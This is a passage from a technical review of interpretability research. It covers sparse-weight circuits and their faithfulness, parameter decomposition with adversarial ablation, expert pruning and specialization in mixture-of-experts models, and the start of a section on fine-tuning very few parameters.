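2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the string must end. A positive value there favours a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

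Even though the network is sparse, the two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this string-closing mechanism have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text.

Gao and colleagues tested their explanation of the nested-list circuit on new inputs. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second head uses a threshold on that average to detect a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so if the explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

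### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. To test whether a circuit was necessary for its task, they ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged performance on the task.

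Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, since each neuron has fewer connections and there are more places to put them. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and nonzero weights scattered among zeros do not form such blocks.

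### Circuits that are readable but unfaithful

The experiments with random networks showed that a learned mask can create an ability the full network doesn't have. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether this also happens in weight-sparse models. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, keeping between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights nonzero, and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits.

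In one of Drori's tasks, the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and the same sentence about Leo with "he". He then replaced the answers with nonsense, making "when" the right answer after a woman's name and "is" the right answer after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with a loss below 0.05, or roughly 95% probability. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task was harder. But the search could still build a small circuit for something the model had never learned to do.

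Drori also showed that the search can find a circuit that misrepresents how the model does a task. The prompts were sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the search used only pairs of names of opposite gender. On those prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, but the two rules give different answers when both names are male. The full model completed 81% of same-gender prompts correctly, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits followed only the second rule.

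Some nodes also played a different role in the circuit than in the full model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only channels that respond to names and are nearly inactive elsewhere.

Drori's searches used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from Gao's group, was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since the group had generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation. The commenter accepted the evidence that nodes and attention patterns behave differently after pruning. Drori criticizes only the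 search and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

The necessity test partly answers this criticism by showing that the full model depends on the circuit's nodes. But a node can be necessary yet do a different job in the full model than in the circuit. The list-length experiment is better evidence for that particular circuit, since it correctly predicted an error in the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues report that resample ablation of the supposedly irrelevant nodes is a much harder test than mean ablation.

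### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the mask search by zeroing one MLP weight at a time and recording where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to examine the most affected passages and write short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the token is a year" or "the previous token is a quotation mark".

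To score a rule, they measured the model's loss with the weight kept only where the rule applied, and then with it kept only where the rule did not apply. For example, suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping it only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.002, which undoes 80% of the increase. Keeping it only where the rule does not apply gives 2.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

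| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a reliable rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the sparse models, far more weights have a narrow, describable role, including about a quarter of those with the largest effects. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may matter in many unrelated contexts, and others have effects too small to measure reliably. The test also misses redundant weights because it removes only one weight at a time.

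### Splitting a trained network into subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the original dense network and look for better units within its weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called rank-one subcomponents, plus a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, v and u. For an input vector x, it adds (v · x)u to the output, so v determines what it responds to and u determines what it adds. With v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 2), for example, the input (3, 1) gives 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8). The input (3, −3) gives zero, so removing the subcomponent would have no effect on that input.

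A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. They train a second neural network to estimate the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be partly or completely removed there without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means it cannot be reduced at all. Training adjusts the subcomponents and these estimates together, penalising both high importance values and any change in the model's output when subcomponents estimated to be unimportant are removed.

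### Why unused parts must be removable in any combination

The simplest check, removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once as the mask searches above do with nodes, can wrongly count subcomponents as unused when their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of "her" by 4 and another lowers it by 4. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so this check would count both as unused, even though the model's output depends on the first, whose removal alone would lower the logit by 4.

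Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training text gets its own invented component, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked as the only one needed. Every text would pass the simple check, although the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. If the other invented components were switched back on, they would interfere and make the output wrong.

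The stricter requirement is therefore that any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed. With 1,000 of them there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, even without partial removal, which is too many to try. Bushnaq and colleagues instead try random combinations and also search for the most damaging one. This search, called adversarial ablation, gives each subcomponent a multiplier between its g and 1 and uses gradients to adjust the multipliers to change the output as much as possible. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, and one with g = 0 can take any strength from off to fully on.

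A comment under Drori's post, from a researcher working on parameter decomposition, proposed the same remedy for circuits in sparse models. A search that is free to remove many nodes can choose a set whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The nonsense circuit would probably fail if an adversary could restore some of the removed nodes.

Adversarial ablation can also be too strict. Thousands of subcomponents that normally make tiny, unrelated contributions might together change the answer if an adversary chooses which combination to ablate. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled rule for how much adversarial ablation a good decomposition should withstand.

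### About 205 subcomponents per token

The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 of the live subcomponents (2.1%) had some importance at a given token position.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Average used per position |
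|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The other 28,940 slots in the decomposition are spare capacity in the method, so they aren't evidence of idle weights in the network. In a separate comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of slots eightfold, and the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The live count therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of slots, whereas it did for two methods that decompose activations.

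The 2.1% is a share of the subcomponents, not of the weights. A single subcomponent usually contributes to every entry of its matrix, so even a few can involve all of that matrix's weights.

The selected subcomponents also reproduce the model only approximately. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a short search for damaging combinations. The divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some subcomponents that count as unused can therefore still matter in certain combinations.

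### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of subcomponents sufficient for a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They ran the search in two ways, once with all other subcomponents removed and once with random and adversarial ablation.

| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability of "her", adversarial ablation |
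|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six form two readable pathways. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". This circuit does very well on the usual test of sufficiency, giving the right answer a higher probability than the full model does.

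The six subcomponents are sufficient only when everything else is off. In the full network, other pathways promote other words, and the six can't suppress them. The larger set comes much closer to giving the right answer whatever the remaining subcomponents do, though at 0.443 it falls short of the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that all 150 probably play some role. They think the same problem affects much of the research that identifies subnetworks by masking, including searches that use only random ablation. A set of 14 subcomponents found using only random ablation for the same sentence also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

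The simple test can also miss subcomponents that the model needs, as it did for the prompt "< u , v >". The model has to close the angle bracket, and the search with adversarial ablation kept 158 subcomponents for this. Some of them carry information to "v" through the second layer's attention. Removing these from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the set of 158, with everything outside the set switched off, left the probability at about 1. When everything outside the set was adversarially ablated instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result for the full model.

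### A small share per token and nearly everything in total

Each token position uses 2.1% of the live subcomponents, but the network may still need the other 97.9% at other positions, because every live subcomponent has, by definition, some importance somewhere in the text. At 205 subcomponents per position, with none shared between positions, 49 positions would be enough to use all 9,972 (49 × 205 = 10,045).

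Two subcomponents in the second layer's attention, which help the model attend to recent tokens, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Others respond only to particular contexts, such as the first character of an emoticon. A test suite without emoticons could leave those subcomponents unused, and deleting them would then cause no visible damage until the model processed text with an emoticon.

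Networks with sparse activations show the same pattern more directly. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block (about 0.1%) to fire on any token. Yet only 3.5% of the neurons were dead (firing on less than one token in a million). For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the expected word's original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. These circuits passed only the simpler test, in which all other neurons are set to zero.

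### How far the methods have scaled

Neither method has been scaled to anything near the size of the largest models. Gao and colleagues could not keep their networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the size limit and the cost of training as obstacles.

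One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results on small models, but they suggest that some of the dense model's signals correspond to parts of the sparse one.

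Parameter decomposition has been applied to larger models only one matrix at a time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether a component had a coherent role, they showed a language model four texts that activated the component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Gemma, the language model chose correctly 20% of the time with components from Goodfire's method, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with components from their own. Their method ties each component to a feature of the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. They dropped the requirement that components be independently removable because it had mixed or harmful effects in their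 experiments. Their components may therefore be easier to interpret but fail to meet Goodfire's standard for deciding which components the model uses.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by replacing a dense matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This requires no new model and little or no data. They replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and found circuits that needed fewer connections than those from competing methods to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, and trained the nonzero values further to stop the errors in each matrix from accumulating.

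## Which experts a mixture-of-experts model needs for translation

Researchers must choose how to divide a dense model into parts before they can measure how much of it a task needs. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, and the router's choices show which ones run during a task. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) used records of these choices to find out how many experts translation requires.

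The main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20.9 billion weights, over 90% of them in the experts. Each of its 24 layers has 32 experts, and the router picks four of them (12.5%) for each token.

### Ranking experts by routing mass

The router gives each of the four chosen experts a weight, and the four weights add up to 1. The other 28 experts get a weight of 0. If w(t, e) is the weight of expert e on token t, the expert's *routing mass* over T tokens is its average weight:

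mass(e) = (1/T) Σₜ w(t, e)

For example, an expert with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.1 on three tokens has a routing mass of 0.2. An expert can have a high mass because the router picks it often or because it gets a large weight when picked.

Martin and colleagues calculated these averages while the model translated between English and four other languages: German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. The passages came from FLORES, a collection of the same texts in many languages. The averages covered the instruction, the passage and the model's translation.

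They then kept more experts in layers where routing depends more on the language, because earlier research had found that language-specific processing happens mostly in the first and last layers. They measured this dependence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, d, between a layer's routing on English text and its routing on the same text in the other language. d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no expert in common.

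Every layer keeps at least four experts, because the router has to pick four. With L layers of E experts each, and an average of k experts removed per layer, the number left to distribute is

B = L(E − k) − 4L,

and a layer with divergence d keeps 4 + B × d / (sum of d over all layers). Removing half of GPT-OSS's experts leaves 384, of which 96 fill the minimum places and 288 remain to be distributed. A layer with 5% of the total divergence keeps 4 + 14.4, or about 18 experts, while a layer with 2% keeps about 10. If a layer's quota exceeds 32, the excess goes to the other layers.

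Pruning removes the experts with the lowest routing mass in each layer. The router then picks four of the remaining experts, so a token that would have used a removed expert goes to the next best one.

### Half of the experts for the task, an eighth for each token

Martin and colleagues scored translations with xCOMET, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1, and counted malformed outputs as 0. The scores below are averages for translation in both directions between English and five languages: German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. WMT24++ is a second translation benchmark.

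| Experts removed | Weights left | Further training | FLORES score | Loss | WMT24++ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.9 billion | None | 0.942 | – | 0.830 |
| 50% | 11.3 billion | None | 0.930 | 0.012 | 0.812 |
| 62.5% | 9.0 billion | None | 0.896 | 0.046 | 0.771 |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | None | 0.859 | 0.082 | 0.734 |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.904 | 0.038 | 0.786 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.902 | 0.039 | 0.789 |
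| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.871 | 0.071 | 0.747 |

Half of the experts are therefore almost enough for translation without further training, although each token uses only an eighth of them. The pruned model has slightly more than half of the original weights (54%) because it keeps all the attention heads and other shared parts.

The choice of experts mattered a great deal. In a smaller test on the four languages used for ranking, the full model scored 0.883. With half of the experts removed, it scored 0.864 when Martin and colleagues chose which to remove by their own method, and 0.377 when they chose at random. Removing the same number from every layer, still in order of routing mass, gave 0.845. REAP, a ranking that also considers the size of each expert's output, gave 0.801 with equal numbers per layer. Routing mass was thus a better guide than REAP on GPT-OSS, but REAP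 did better at high levels of pruning on a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The pruned model was then trained further to reproduce the original model's translations of English passages into the same five languages. After this training, the model with 75% of its experts removed still scored 0.039 below the baseline, although Martin and colleagues describe it as recovering baseline performance. Much of the gain came from restoring the ability to finish the task. Before the training, heavily pruned models often produced malformed text, repeated themselves endlessly or gave no final answer, though the translations they completed could still score well. Siam and colleagues' pruned mathematics models failed in a similar way.

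When 87.5% of the experts are removed, each layer has exactly four left and every token uses all of them, so the whole task uses the same share of experts as a single token. Without further training, this model failed on every input. After further training, it scored 0.930 on translation into English, close to the original model's 0.958, but its score on translation out of English was 0.812, down from 0.926. Writing in many languages apparently needs more of the experts than understanding those languages does.

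The size of even the smallest of these models is weak evidence of how many weights translation needs in principle. TranslateGemma-4B, a Google model trained for translation, has 4.3 billion weights and scored 0.945 on the same test, well above the 0.871 scored by the pruned GPT-OSS, which has 4.2 billion.

### Languages and subjects not used for the ranking

Russian, Spanish and Mandarin were not used to rank the experts, but in models without further training, pruning lowered their scores in much the same way as it did for the four languages that were used. The tuned models can't provide the same evidence because their training included all three languages.

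Martin and colleagues also ranked the experts separately for each of the four original languages and kept the top quarter. On average, the sets for two languages had 74% of their combined experts in common, compared with 16% for random sets of the same size. All four sets shared 58%, compared with 1% by chance. Some of this overlap was to be expected because all the rankings came from translating the same English passages with similar instructions. But a model pruned for translation out of English also translated well into English, so the ranking had found experts that were useful in both directions.

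The ranking also transferred to other kinds of text, including European legal documents, technical writing in Bengali, and song lyrics, novels and subtitles in Egyptian Arabic. Absolute scores differed from those on FLORES but declined along similar curves.

Further training helped some languages less than others. In another version of the experiment, Martin and colleagues removed 75% of the experts and trained the model on FLORES translations. Scores for translation from English fell by 0.017 for German, 0.102 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.079 for Bengali.

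### Removing the most-used experts instead

Martin and colleagues tested whether the full model depends on the retained experts by reversing their ranking and removing the experts with the highest routing mass. Performance fell sooner than with random removal. Reversing the layer quotas, so that layers with more language-dependent routing kept fewer experts, hurt performance more than giving every layer the same number. Performance collapsed earliest when they reversed both the ranking and the quotas.

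The result supports the claim that the retained experts are necessary as a group. Martin and colleagues did not remove them individually, so it doesn't show that each one is necessary. It also doesn't show that the group is specific to translation, because they tested no other task. The removed experts could be redundant for every task or essential for writing code.

### How few experts a token can manage with

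Designers choose how many experts process each token, and that number may be higher than necessary. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each of the model's 40 layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts (3.1%) per token, and one further expert always runs.

Lowering the number of chosen experts from eight to four, with no other change, reduced the model's score on MMLU from 81.65% to 77.00%. Chen and Yao found that most of this loss came from a side effect on the weights of the remaining experts. The router gives every expert a probability, and the model divides the probabilities of the chosen experts by their sum so that their weights add up to 1. With fewer experts the sum is smaller, so each remaining expert gets a larger weight than it had in training.

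Suppose a router picks four experts with probabilities 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 0.10, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If only the top two run, their sum is 0.07 and their weights rise to 0.57 and 0.43. Dividing by the old sum of 0.10 would keep them at 0.4 and 0.3. Chen and Yao therefore separated the two numbers:

weight of expert i = pᵢ / (sum of the k₂ largest probabilities), for the top k₁ experts

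Here k₁ is the number of experts that run, and k₂ sets how much weight their outputs get. With k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 16, the MMLU score was 81.30%, a loss of 0.35 points. On school math word problems, the full model scored 95.0%, the simple reduction to four experts scored 88.4%, and the corrected reduction scored 94.4%. Running 1.6% of the routed experts in each layer can therefore be nearly enough for one token.

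But the experts have to be the right ones. When Chen and Yao kept eight experts per token but chose them at random, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.6 to 117.4. Keeping the router's choices but giving all eight experts the same weight raised it only to 9.95.

Nearly every expert runs at least once over a large number of tokens. Chen and Yao recorded which experts ran on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of computer code. In each set, the median layer had no experts that never ran, and no layer had more than one. The model thus uses about 3% of its experts for one token and practically 100% for a large body of text. Since hardly any expert is idle, those that seem unnecessary for a task are either redundant or needed only for other inputs. Which is more common depends partly on what experts specialise in, and researchers disagree about that.

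### The case for specialists by subject

The simplest view is that different experts handle different subjects, such as medicine and code. On this view, a model can hold a great deal of knowledge yet use little compute on each question, because a medical question never needs the experts for code.

Chen and Yao found that Qwen3.6 tends to use different experts for Wikipedia text and code. For each kind of text, they listed the 64 experts in each layer that the model used most. On average, the two lists shared 16.4% of their experts, while random lists would share 25%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two routing patterns averaged 0.258 nats, about 8,000 times what random variation between samples of the same kind would give. It grew from 0.135 in the first layer to 0.338 in the last.

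### The case for a standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that the same small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, does most of the processing in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 64 or 128 experts per layer, using MMLU questions that they sorted into nine domains, such as physics, law and business, and the humanities.

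For each domain, the researchers ranked a layer's experts by average routing weight. To be a candidate for the committee, an expert had to rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. The researchers then kept each candidate unless another had both a higher average rank and a more stable one.

The committees had two to five experts each. In nine example layers, the committee's share of all routing weight ranged from 29.7%, for two experts in OLMoE, to 70.5%, for four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It was more than half in six of the nine layers. Common words such as "the" and "which" often went to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and that the other experts supply knowledge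 of particular subjects.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Doing this in three layers at different depths cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to at least 36%. With the committee off in the deepest of these layers, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, far fewer than guessing would produce. This suggests that the damage affected the model's ability to answer at all, not only its knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing other experts, so the experiment can't establish how specific the damage is to the committee.

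They recorded routing only at the last token of each question, which may also have favoured their conclusion. At that point in a multiple-choice test, the model has to choose an answer letter whatever the subject, so similar routing there wouldn't rule out different routing in the rest of the question.

Gini coefficients support the same conclusion. They measure inequality, from 0 when all experts have equal shares to nearly 1 when a few have almost everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues' three models averaged between 0.90 and 0.95. Chen and Yao, who counted every token, obtained 0.58 on Wikipedia text and 0.49 on code. The models and the exact quantities differ, so the choice of which tokens to count may account for only part of the gap.

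### The case for geometry

According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, expert choice follows the geometry of the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The router multiplies a token's hidden state h by a matrix P to get one score per expert, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

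The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which hidden states vary most.

Tokens that go to the same expert can still have very different hidden states. Suppose expert A's score is the first number in the hidden state and expert B's score is the second. The states (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9) are close together and both go to A, but so does (9, −4), which is far from both. In measurements on five models, nearby hidden states had similar scores, while distant ones had either similar or different scores.

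This account can explain why texts on different subjects use different experts, since such texts tend to produce different hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that standing committees reflect information that most hidden states share. But they argue that routing patterns often don't match human categories. They ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by many language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. A solution's author affected routing about as much as the problem did. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60% of these experts, roughly as many as solutions to different problems by the same author.

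Training can shape the geometry too. Many models are trained with a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from overusing some experts. A component μ shared by every hidden state would otherwise push all tokens towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that, in a simplified model, the penalty leads the router to add nearly the same amount to every expert's score in response to μ. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts rank highest. They saw signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B but not in models trained without the penalty.

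In another experiment, they kept only 12 experts in the last two layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the ones the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error on four unrelated topics rose by less than 10% while it was only reading prompts, but rose substantially once the text included its answers. In these layers, the model used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon until it began to answer. A pruning test on prompts alone would therefore have classed important experts as unnecessary. Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by including the generated translations in their ranking.

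### The case for many small specialities

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated small topics, or *micro-domains*. One expert in their study responded both to instructions for the C programming language and to the names of herbs and spices. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with neurons that store several features.

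They give two reasons to expect related topics to be spread across experts. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, whereas closely related topics would often compete for the same neurons. The load-balancing penalty may have a similar effect. If a training batch covers only a few subjects but the penalty requires even use of all experts, the router has to spread each subject over many of them.

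To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it. They then had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, they reasoned, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average:

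50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in a late layer of GPT-OSS and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, so an expert's features were more closely related than a random selection but far too varied to fit in one cluster. Requiring a single cluster may be too strict, though, since a broad subject such as medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50.

Lasy and colleagues also reply to the evidence from pruning that some experts specialize in a subject. Researchers have removed half of a model's experts with little damage to its coding ability, and others have turned safety refusals on and off by disabling a few experts. These results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. Even if an expert often runs on Spanish text, Spanish may be only a small share of the text it processes. The same reply applies to Martin and colleagues' translation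 experts.

### Specialised neurons inside shared experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the disagreement comes from treating an expert as a single unit. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and an expert used for many subjects may use different neurons for each. Li and Subramani's comparison of MLP blocks and neurons raised the same possibility for dense models.

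Zhou and colleagues studied six models with text from nine groups. Four subjects (general conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese) each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of longer texts, and code had only the latter. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

importance = √( Σₜ (p × a)² ) × ‖w‖

For token t, p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, or 0 if the expert doesn't run, and a is the neuron's activation. The vector w is what the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. A neuron with a high score is active but may not be necessary.

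The top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each group. The sets selected from two separate samples of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. Each group therefore has a fairly stable set of important neurons, and a smaller part of that set is also important for other groups.

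Two medical samples might share neurons only because the router sends both to the same experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but the neurons were chosen at random. If an expert has 1,000 neurons and 100 are selected for each sample, the two samples would share an average of 10 by chance. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this baseline, so shared experts alone don't explain the shared neurons.

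Zhou and colleagues then checked whether these neurons explain the routing. Among neurons important to only one group, they divided each group's share in an expert by its share in the whole layer. If medicine accounts for 10% of such neurons in the layer but 40% in one expert, that expert's medical enrichment is 4. In the six models, 13% to 23% of the experts were significantly enriched for a typical group, and these experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons important only to that group.

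The router also tended to send text to the experts enriched for that text's group. These experts' share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher on their own group's text than on other text. Part of this relation is automatic because the importance score includes the router's weight. Correcting for how often each expert ran weakened the relation, but it remained positive in every model.

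These results are compatible with much of each view. The router favours certain experts for certain subjects, as the specialist view predicts. But those experts also contain neurons for other subjects, which is why many of them look general when researchers examine whole experts. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the sharing between subjects to tokens that occur in all of them, and common words also featured in the standing committee. The study doesn't test the geometric account, which concerns how the router chooses experts and is compatible with specialised neurons. It also doesn't establish how finely neurons divide a subject such as medicine into smaller topics.

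The format of the text also affected which neurons were important. Multiple-choice questions and longer texts on the same subject shared only 35% of their important neurons, averaged over several selection sizes. Two samples in the same format shared 61% for longer texts and 67% for multiple-choice questions. A set of "medical neurons" found with multiple-choice questions may therefore omit many that the model uses to write medical advice.

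### Why a subset for one domain can fail in another

Chen and Yao's results for Qwen3.6 show that experts ranked on one domain can be a poor choice for another. They kept the top 128 of the 256 experts in each layer and calculated how much of the original routing on code went to those experts. The top experts ranked on code received 81.3% of it, while those ranked on Wikipedia text received only 38.0%, less than the roughly 50% that a random half would receive.

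Together, the two sets of 128 covered 198 of the 256 experts, with only 58 in both. A model that kept both sets would retain 77% of the original experts to cover two domains. Adding mathematics, medicine or other languages could raise that share.

In translation, by contrast, the experts for one language were largely the same as those for another. Martin and colleagues varied the language and the subject of the text, but the model was always translating. Their inputs differed much less from each other than ordinary prose differs from program code.

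Retained routing is only an indirect measure, since another expert may process a token nearly as well as its preferred one. But test scores also suggest that pruning for one domain can harm others. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mosaic Pruning* that rankings based on general text keep experts that are moderately useful everywhere and discard specialists, which leads to severe losses in mathematics and code. They instead group experts by how well they perform in different domains and keep a representative of each group. When they kept four of the eight experts per layer in Mixtral-8x7B, this method raised the average on seven general tests from 62.4 to 69.0, compared with 75.5 for the full model. They report an average gain of 8.9% on specialised tasks such as mathematics and code.

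Pruning individual neurons doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues kept half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, chosen for their total importance across eleven domains. The pruned model solved 4% of the problems in one test of short Python programs and 0.6% in another. When they instead chose half of the neurons using only the five domains that involve writing longer texts, the model solved 66.8% and 63.4%.

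## What fine-tuning a handful of parameters shows

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning experiments keep the whole network, and some measure how few parameters have to change for it to do a task much better. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters.

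### How 13 numbers can adjust a whole model

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model and adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheaper method, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million weights. If A is a single column and B a single row, training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The correction AB still has 16 million entries, but every row is a multiple of B, so its rank is 1. For a correction of rank r, A has r columns and B has r rows. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in Llama3-8B.

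A later method, LoRA-XS, takes most of the correction from W itself. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these pieces and sorts them by size. LoRA-XS keeps the r largest. Their directions form the matrices U and V, their sizes form Σ, and training adjusts only a small r × r matrix R:

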